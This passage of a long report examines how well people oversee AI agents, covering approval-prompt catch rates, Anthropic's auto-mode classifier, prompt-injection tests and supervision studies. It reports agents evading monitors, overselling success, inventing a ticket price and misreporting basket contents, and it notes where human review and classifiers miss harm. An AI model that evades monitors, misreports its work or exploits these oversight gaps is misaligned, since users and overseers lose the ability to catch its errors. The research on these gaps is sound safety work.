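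| Reviewer | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 999 | 0 of 1 | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 999 | 1 of 1 | 99.9% |
| Fussy but inattentive to danger | 30 of 999 | 0 of 1 | 97% |
| Fussy and alert to danger | 29 of 999 | 1 of 1 | 97% |

The last two have the same approval rate, although one catches every harmful command and the other none. In this example, users who refuse 3 percent of prompts refuse 30 times as many actions as there are harmful ones, so most of their refusals must have other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. Measuring the catch rate requires showing people a command known to be harmful and counting how many refuse it.

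Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them. But a plan can need changes without being dangerous, and users normally ask for changes by rejecting it. The button in Anthropic's documentation reads "No, keep planning". The gap between 39 and 3 percent may be due more to how often plans need changes than to how closely people read.

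Many users have also reduced the prompts or turned them off. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes sensible choices as well as reckless ones, since letting a project's tests run without asking does little harm. A more worrying finding is that 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

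### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. For comparison, Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model) decides whether to allow or block each action in the user's place.

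The testers refused 13.6 percent of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using the classifier and human approval together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People refused 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but 5 percent of those it missed, perhaps because some commands were harder for both people and the classifier to recognise.

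With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two points either way. It is less certain that the figure applies to programmers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Being in a laboratory affected people similarly in one of the browser studies. A programmer might also recognise the name of their own customer database in a command that meant nothing to a paid tester. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

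Real users therefore probably do better, though nobody has shown by how much. They would have to do almost four times as well to catch half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's article gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obvious the danger was.

Each person also saw only one planted command, so the test can't show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or whether one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. Better prompts might help in the first case. In the second, a company could assign its reviews to the careful people, but a phone agent can ask only its own user for approval.

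### Tired people or different people?

The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation or consent fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who read every prompt work slowly and may finish the session before reaching 50, so the later group may include fewer of them.

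A made-up example shows how strong this sorting would have to be. Suppose careful testers always catch 30 percent of dangerous commands and hasty ones always catch 3 percent, so no individual gets worse over time. If half of the testers who saw the command early were careful, the early catch rate would be 16.5 percent. For the late rate to fall to 5 percent, only about one in 14 of the testers who saw it late could be careful. Sorting could therefore explain part of the drop, but it could explain all of it only if nearly all the careful testers were missing from the long sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command early or late, so the 5 percent may represent only a few refusals.

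Following the same people over time avoids this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the software-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

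Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving. If it was, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and found less to comment on. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. This rules out a general drop in standards, but it is also consistent with only the agents having improved. The three-week experiment with app permissions is better evidence that individuals refuse less over time, because the researchers knew which requests the students should have refused.

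The drop, whatever its cause, accounts for only a small part of the failure in Anthropic's test, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, but shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. If half of Anthropic's testers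 had read carefully and recognised what they read, the catch rate would have been at least three times as high.

### Automated review as the new default

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Anthropic also warns there that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

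The earlier article by Anthropic describes how the classifier worked at the time. Harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip it. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse can't influence its decision. A fast first check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second check re-examines what the first one blocked. The second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but it also raised the share of dangerous ones missed from 6.6 to 17 percent in a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate with both checks could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

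The case for auto mode is that it catches more dangerous commands than the people whose review it replaces. Its classifier misses 11 or even 17 percent of them, whereas testers missed 86 percent, and a quarter of sessions had no prompts at all. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the difference might reflect who uses each mode or what they use it for. The comparison also excluded unflagged sessions and relied on an AI model to grade the harm.

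Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's agent Codex are more informative about automated review. Its automated reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19 to 5.8 percent.

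One objection is that the classifier has to infer what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for example because they had approved something similar earlier. The same mistake could happen with the grocery order, since the user accepted a delivery to their mother's address last week. People can also catch things that a classifier misses. Some of the 52 actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them.

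Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Its experiment compared the classifier with only one kind of human review, in which people answer a long series of mostly pointless questions. Fewer or better questions might have produced a higher catch rate. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that serve real customers.

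A classifier could also select which actions the user is asked to approve. Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 89 percent of those and 0.4 percent of the rest. It would block about nine harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. In auto mode, the agent usually responds to a block by finding another way to do the task. If the agent asked the user about each blocked action instead, nearly one prompt in five would concern a harmful action, compared with one in 1,000 if it asked about every action.

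### Errands described in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three arrangements, including one like this, on 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

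| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Many of the approvals of unrequested actions may not have been mistakes. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which some would consider helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 percent of the unrequested actions.

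Removing harmless prompts did not raise the catch rate. The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so seven of its ten prompts called for a refusal, but people still approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions. This is evidence that removing pointless questions is not enough to make people choose well. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are too few to tire most people.

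The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two groups is slightly weaker.

None of Yan's seven actions included a mistake like the mother's address, where the user wants the groceries and the agent gets only one detail wrong.

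### Checks at better moments

A user can check an agent's work after every step, only at the end, or at a few points in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out which points would save the most time. After an error, the user has to find the first wrong step and correct it, and the agent has to redo everything that followed. In simplified form, if each step succeeds with probability *p*, a stretch of *n* steps with a check at the end takes:

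expected time = running time + checking time + (1 − pⁿ) × time to find, correct and redo

Frequent checks take more time, but longer stretches between checks make an error more likely and harder to repair. In the shopping task, the agent completed each of the eight steps correctly 87.5 percent of the time, so it would get all eight right only about a third of the time (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34).

Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the calculated points, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Each check also took 38 percent less time because people had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants,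 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with approval of every step, and they report time and preferences but not the share of errors that participants caught. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The method also counts only time. For the grocery order, checking before payment matters most, because a misdelivered dinner is a much bigger loss than the few seconds that a better-timed check would save.

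Another approach is to let the agent work without interruption but hold back the results. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents that could see what their commands had changed undid the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to review. A phone agent can similarly leave items in a shopping basket for approval, but it can't hold back a message that has already been sent. The user also still has to read the final review.

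### Showing what an action adds up to

A proposed action can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the agent's earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks the user to approve sending "report.csv" to the auditor.

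Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four prompts, made 12 decisions apiece. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| Prompt | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
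| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt told reviewers that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor, but not that this was forbidden. Compared with the short description, it raised the catch rate from 45 to 76 percent but doubled the time per decision.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the combined statement adds anything to the full log. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. Half of all requests were harmful, so participants had far more reason to read them than a phone user would. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation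 to be the main risk when harmful requests are rare.

At 33 seconds each, the grocery household's 18 weekly prompts would take about ten minutes. A single question at checkout would take under two minutes a week. Checking an address should be quicker than tracing where a file came from.

Repeating the user's instruction in the prompt helps when the action contradicts it. But a delivery to the mother's house doesn't contradict "repeat last week's order", because last week's order went there, so the prompt would still need to show both addresses.

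## Watching an agent work: which mistakes people miss

An approval prompt pauses the agent only at points its designers chose. To catch any other mistake, the user has to watch the agent, as Google asks Gemini's users to do, or check its work afterwards. In two recent laboratory studies, people checking an agent's work missed about half of its errors and were often confident that nothing was wrong. Supervision helped more in a third study, in which people oversaw an agent on web pages designed to mislead users.

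### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Many websites use dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box ticked in advance or a false countdown. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation web pages, each with a task and one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. Participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

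Operator's real watch mode lets the user take over at any time, but the study only simulated this. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its plan shown as text beside the browser. They could pause the recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have stopped a live agent in time.

| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
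|---|---|---|
| Advertising consent ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| Subscription that requires sharing personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Data sharing hidden in long terms | 20% | 33% |
| Sign-up form that blocks a comment | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

With supervision, the average avoidance rate across all 16 designs rose from 72 percent to about 85 percent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows that the rate rose in ten, stayed at 100 percent in four and fell in two.

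Much of the improvement probably came from Operator itself. In earlier tests without a supervisor, it avoided the 11 designs in the last row and paused to ask the user about the other five. If it did the same in the recordings, anyone who let those 11 videos play would have counted as avoiding the manipulation. The five designs where Operator needed a decision are better evidence about supervision, and the average for those rose from 33 to 54 percent.

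Supervisors also avoided manipulations by ending tasks early. They often stopped the first time the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they had not noticed the manipulation. This was easy because the study did not penalize them for abandoning a task.

### A ticked box and a sign-up form

Supervision helped most with the pre-ticked box, which gave consent to share personal information for advertising during a task to subscribe to a content creator's store. The percentages correspond to 4 of 12 people working alone and 8 of 10 supervisors. Chance would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time, which is weak evidence in a study that compares 16 designs.

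This design closely resembles the mother's address because in both cases the agent causes the error by leaving a setting alone. In the earlier test, agents running on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noted that the box was already ticked and left it that way. Most supervisors did better, which is encouraging for the grocery order. However, the supervisors were looking at a full-sized page with nothing else to do, and Operator may have paused to ask them about the box.

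Supervision didn't help with the sign-up form. The task was to post a comment under a video, but a form required the user to register first. Participants counted as avoiding the manipulation only if they abandoned the task. Four of 10 did so when working alone and three of 12 when supervising an agent, too small a difference to show that supervision did harm.

The form blocked the page, so nobody could have missed it. Participants accepted it because they thought registration was normal, and one pointed out that some websites require a login to post. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, since people may reasonably give an email address in order to comment. But someone supervising a phone agent could let a real mistake through because it looks normal. For example, they might see the mother's address, remember last week's delivery and think nothing is wrong.

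### Looking where the agent is acting

After each task, Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen a design that tried to push or trick them. Participants said no 66 percent of the time when supervising Operator and 59 percent of the time when working alone. With about 176 answers in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. Supervisors may also have had less to notice, because Operator had often already avoided the manipulation.

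The interviews are better evidence that supervision narrowed people's attention. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and two others had looked only at the browser tab it opened. Another participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." One person accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the page, noticed that the bags might be smaller and no longer wanted them.

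The display made supervision harder. Eight participants said they switched between the written plan and the browser and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less time to consider whether the choice was good.

Following the agent closely helps people catch some errors. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a live browser agent that they could pause or override. They stepped in when it clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or ignored a price limit. Some realised they had a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent go against it. But participants' explanations of why they stepped in leave out any errors they didn't notice. If the agent never touches the address field, for example, a supervisor following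 its taps has no particular reason to look there.

### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors so they could measure directly which ones people missed. They gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic test, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

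Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In the other 43 they handed in faulty code, and in 34 of those (79 percent) they rated their confidence in it at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most participants did check the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect:

| What participants did | Tasks | Share of the row above |
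|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this route. They most often failed at choosing what to check. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed that defect. In another task, the code wrongly merged classes that took place back to back in the same room. Only one of 12 fixed it, yet average confidence was 4.08. The overall figure of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

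Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes, while the computer recorded their typing and cursor movements. Neither eye movements nor cursor movements reliably distinguished the tasks where people fixed the defect from those where they missed it. But participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself rather than more careful checking.

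### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure may make people more alert to mistakes in the agent's next task, and that this effect may fade after a single success. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between.

These groups are very small. Twelve people contributed the 24 tasks and only six contributed the 11, so one careless person could account for two misses. Even if all 11 tasks had come from different people, the result would be compatible with a true fix rate of up to about 41 percent. The paper's overall rate also implies 14 fixes across these 35 tasks, but the two groups contain only 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent.

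Fading alertness doesn't explain the pattern well either. People who encountered the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39 percent of the time. If the extra alertness had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39 percent, but it fell far lower. The correct task may have made people complacent, or the six people may have been less careful than the others from the start.

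Participants improved after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

### A redesigned record of the agent's work

A user who was busy while the agent worked can read its record afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first observed 12 people using Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows a written log and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, including a pizza order. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Another task was to compare an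 aquarium's annual pass and daily ticket prices. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The researchers then designed a new record that kept the log and screenshots but added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. They tested it on 12 other people. Each person judged whether the agent's answers to eight finished tasks were correct, using the old record for four tasks and the new one for the other four. Half the answers were wrong.

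| | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each record, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The gain came from accepting two more correct answers. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new record and 271 with the old one.

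When they used the new record, participants were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Some participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's plan seemed reasonable, a common justification in an earlier test of other designs.

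A phone agent's summary could create the same false confidence even when it is true. For example, "Delivery address: same as last order", followed by a green tick, would be accurate even if the user wanted these groceries sent to a different house.

### Knowing that an agent is running

Participants in all these studies knew about the agent, but they still missed 61 percent of the silent defects and 46 percent of the wrong answers. To catch an error, they needed a sign that appears more often when something is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a sign:

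odds of an error after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign with an error ÷ chance of the sign without one)

An agent's chip is on during every order, whether or not it has an error, so seeing the chip doesn't change the odds of an error. A green tick based on the agent's own log is little better if it also appears on most wrong results. Suppose instead that one grocery order in 100 has the wrong address, and that the phone highlights the address in 90 percent of those orders and 5 percent of the others. Seeing the highlight multiplies the odds of an error by 18, which raises its probability from 1 percent to about 15 percent and gives the user a good reason to read the address.

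Serious mistakes may be especially hard to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of 23 kinds of agent failure. Participants expected the more serious kinds, such as bypassing a security control or reporting work the agent had not done, to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and their opinions don't show how often users miss such failures. People may also have rated a failure as more serious because they expected to miss it.

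### From a desktop to a phone

Attention would probably narrow at least as much on a phone. Tang's participants could see much of the web page but still looked mainly at what the agent had selected. Gemini's small progress view shows even less outside the agent's path, and the address may be too small to read.

Phone users who miss an agent's errors are also likely to be highly confident in its work, because this happened in both programming and everyday web research. The redesigned record would be harder to adapt to a phone because it relied on a wide display to show the log, screenshots and checklist together. A phone might have room only for the checklist, and the researchers suspect that its green ticks encourage false confidence.

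The 39 percent catch rate for silent defects depends much more on coding expertise. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Phone users don't need coding expertise or a specially designed test to tell whether their own address is wrong. But they do have to think of checking it, and the programmers most often went wrong in choosing what to check.

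Other conditions in the studies also made mistakes easier to notice than they would be on a phone. Half the answers in the record experiment were wrong, and a third of the programming tasks contained a silent defect, compared with one serious error per 100 orders in the grocery example. Most participants also spent several minutes on one task at a time, while someone talking with a friend may only glance at the agent a few times.

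## How often people interrupt a running agent

Usage logs show how often people interrupt an agent when they are doing their own work and, unlike participants in a supervision experiment, haven't been asked to check it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent.

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

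Automatic approval also rose with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

### Do experienced users keep watching?

Anthropic's encouraging explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users stop checking every step but still watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as new users, which would be surprising if they had simply lost interest in what the agent was doing. On this view, oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters. People who gave up approval prompts but actively watched the agent might not lose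 much, since Anthropic's testers later refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

However, turning the prompts off could raise the interruption rate even if nobody watches more closely. A user with prompts can refuse an unwanted action, whereas a user without them has to interrupt. Suppose that people interrupt at one fixed rate with prompts and another without, and that automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent of turns. To produce the whole increase from 5 to 9 percent, the two rates would have to be 1 and 21 percent:

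0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large, so something else probably changed as well. Experienced users could be watching more closely, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also be different people from the newer users. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the analysis in February had averaged about five a day. Some of the rise in automatic approval may be due to fatigue, which Anthropic gives as a reason why people switch the prompts off.

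Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may interrupt less because the agent has improved, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how closely they are watching.

### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. These were the most common reasons:

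| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
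| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of the users' reasons is specifically about preventing harm. Some corrections must have prevented damage, such as telling Claude it was about to change a live database instead of a test copy. "Excessive" might also cover an agent that did more than the user wanted. But 19 percent of interruptions came from people who had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their minds. Slowness is also much easier to notice than a wrong action, because the user only has to be waiting.

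The five listed reasons account for 68 percent of interruptions. If harm was a separate category among the remaining reasons, it presumably accounted for less than the smallest listed reason, which was 5 percent. For someone who interrupts 9 percent of turns, that would be fewer than one turn in 200.

In the study by Huq and colleagues, participants sometimes stopped a web agent to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo. They did this particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of an earlier error.

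### Why the interruption rate gives no catch rate

An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure the share of harmful turns that users stop. If ten turns in 1,000 are harmful, a user who interrupts 90 may have stopped all ten or none. Finding out would require a count of the harmful turns, which Anthropic's analysis doesn't include.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counts both interruptions and objections that users made after the agent had finished. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. After another 45.7 percent, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. So users stopped the agent while it was still working in only about 9 percent of the turns they objected to (4.5 ÷ 50.2).

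Many of the late objections could hardly have come earlier, because the median turn in these logs lasted about 20 seconds and some faults appear only when the finished program runs. Programmers also lose little by waiting, since they can usually undo a bad edit. If a phone agent's user objects just as late, the agent may already have paid for the groceries. The 9 percent figure also leaves out mistakes that users never noticed, so it may overstate the share of the agent's mistakes that they stopped in time. The exact share is uncertain because the programmers were early adopters and a language model identified the objections.

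Interruptions didn't clearly rise with the one kind of harm that Baumann and colleagues measured, new security weaknesses in code. An automated scanner found almost four times as many of these per line when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when people wrote it all. The interruption rate varied much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how people and the agent divided the work. This is a demanding test of whether people interrupt harmful work, because a security weakness is hard to spot while the agent is still writing.

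A better measure from the same logs would be how often users stepped in during sessions where the agent misbehaved. Baumann and colleagues cite a Transluce analysis that found the agent seriously evading its monitors in 1.9 percent of sessions and overselling its success in 1.8 percent. Those sessions would give a catch rate for each kind of misbehaviour.

### Pauses that the agent starts

To interrupt an agent in time, the user has to be looking at the phone at the right moment. When an agent asks a question or requests approval, it waits for the answer, so the user can be in another room.

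This protection depends on the agent recognising that it should ask, and an agent that treats last week's address as the obvious choice won't ask. Anthropic reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can detect some of its own uncertainty. But the company warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

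In Anthropic's logs, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in the logs Baumann and colleagues studied, it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted. Both comparisons use Claude Code, so the choice of agent can't explain the difference, though the users, dates and classification methods might.

Huq and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask first. They used records of 400 web tasks and sorted their participants into four groups. One group intervened often, another made brief corrections and handed control back, a third tended to take over late and finish the task, and the fourth rarely intervened.

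In a later trial, people rated agents with these predictions 36.8 percent more useful. However, a model trained on the moments when people stepped in can't learn from the errors they overlooked. The researchers also left the fourth group out of the training data, although people who rarely intervene may most need the agent to ask.

### What people do while they wait

Experienced users may not watch their agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They relied on cues such as an unusually long run, and did most of their checking afterwards. The researchers suggest this was partly because the developers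 gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to review.

People who watch a running agent may not learn much. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), ten of 12 daily users of agents said they often watched for errors or wrong assumptions, but participants mostly found the agent's running log illegible. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

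Pu and colleagues then recorded what 16 people did while an agent made videos or built small web tools for them. Each person worked once with the ordinary interface and once with a side chat. The side chat suggested ideas and listed choices the agent had made that the user hadn't specified.

| | Ordinary interface | With the side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Waits recorded | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 s | 72 s |
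| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 (46%) | 7 (11%) |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |

With the ordinary interface, people left the agent's tab in nearly half of the waits, even though most waits lasted little more than a minute. The 35 percent understates how long they looked away, because someone can leave the tab open and pick up a phone, as one participant did to keep the agent in view.

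The side chat helped six participants discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and many said they paid more attention to the side chat than to the code, so they could easily miss anything the side chat didn't list. The study didn't measure how many bad decisions they missed.

A phone agent could use the same idea to tell the user "Delivering to your mother's address". However, the address would appear in the list only if the agent counted leaving a setting unchanged as a decision.

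### Doing sums while an agent fills in a spreadsheet

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to answering a friend while an agent orders groceries. Thirty people solved two-digit sums in a browser while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet in a window behind it. The researchers had instructed the agent to make two errors in each of three columns. In each eight-minute session, participants earned one point per correct sum and three per correct score in the spreadsheet, and lost 12 per wrong score.

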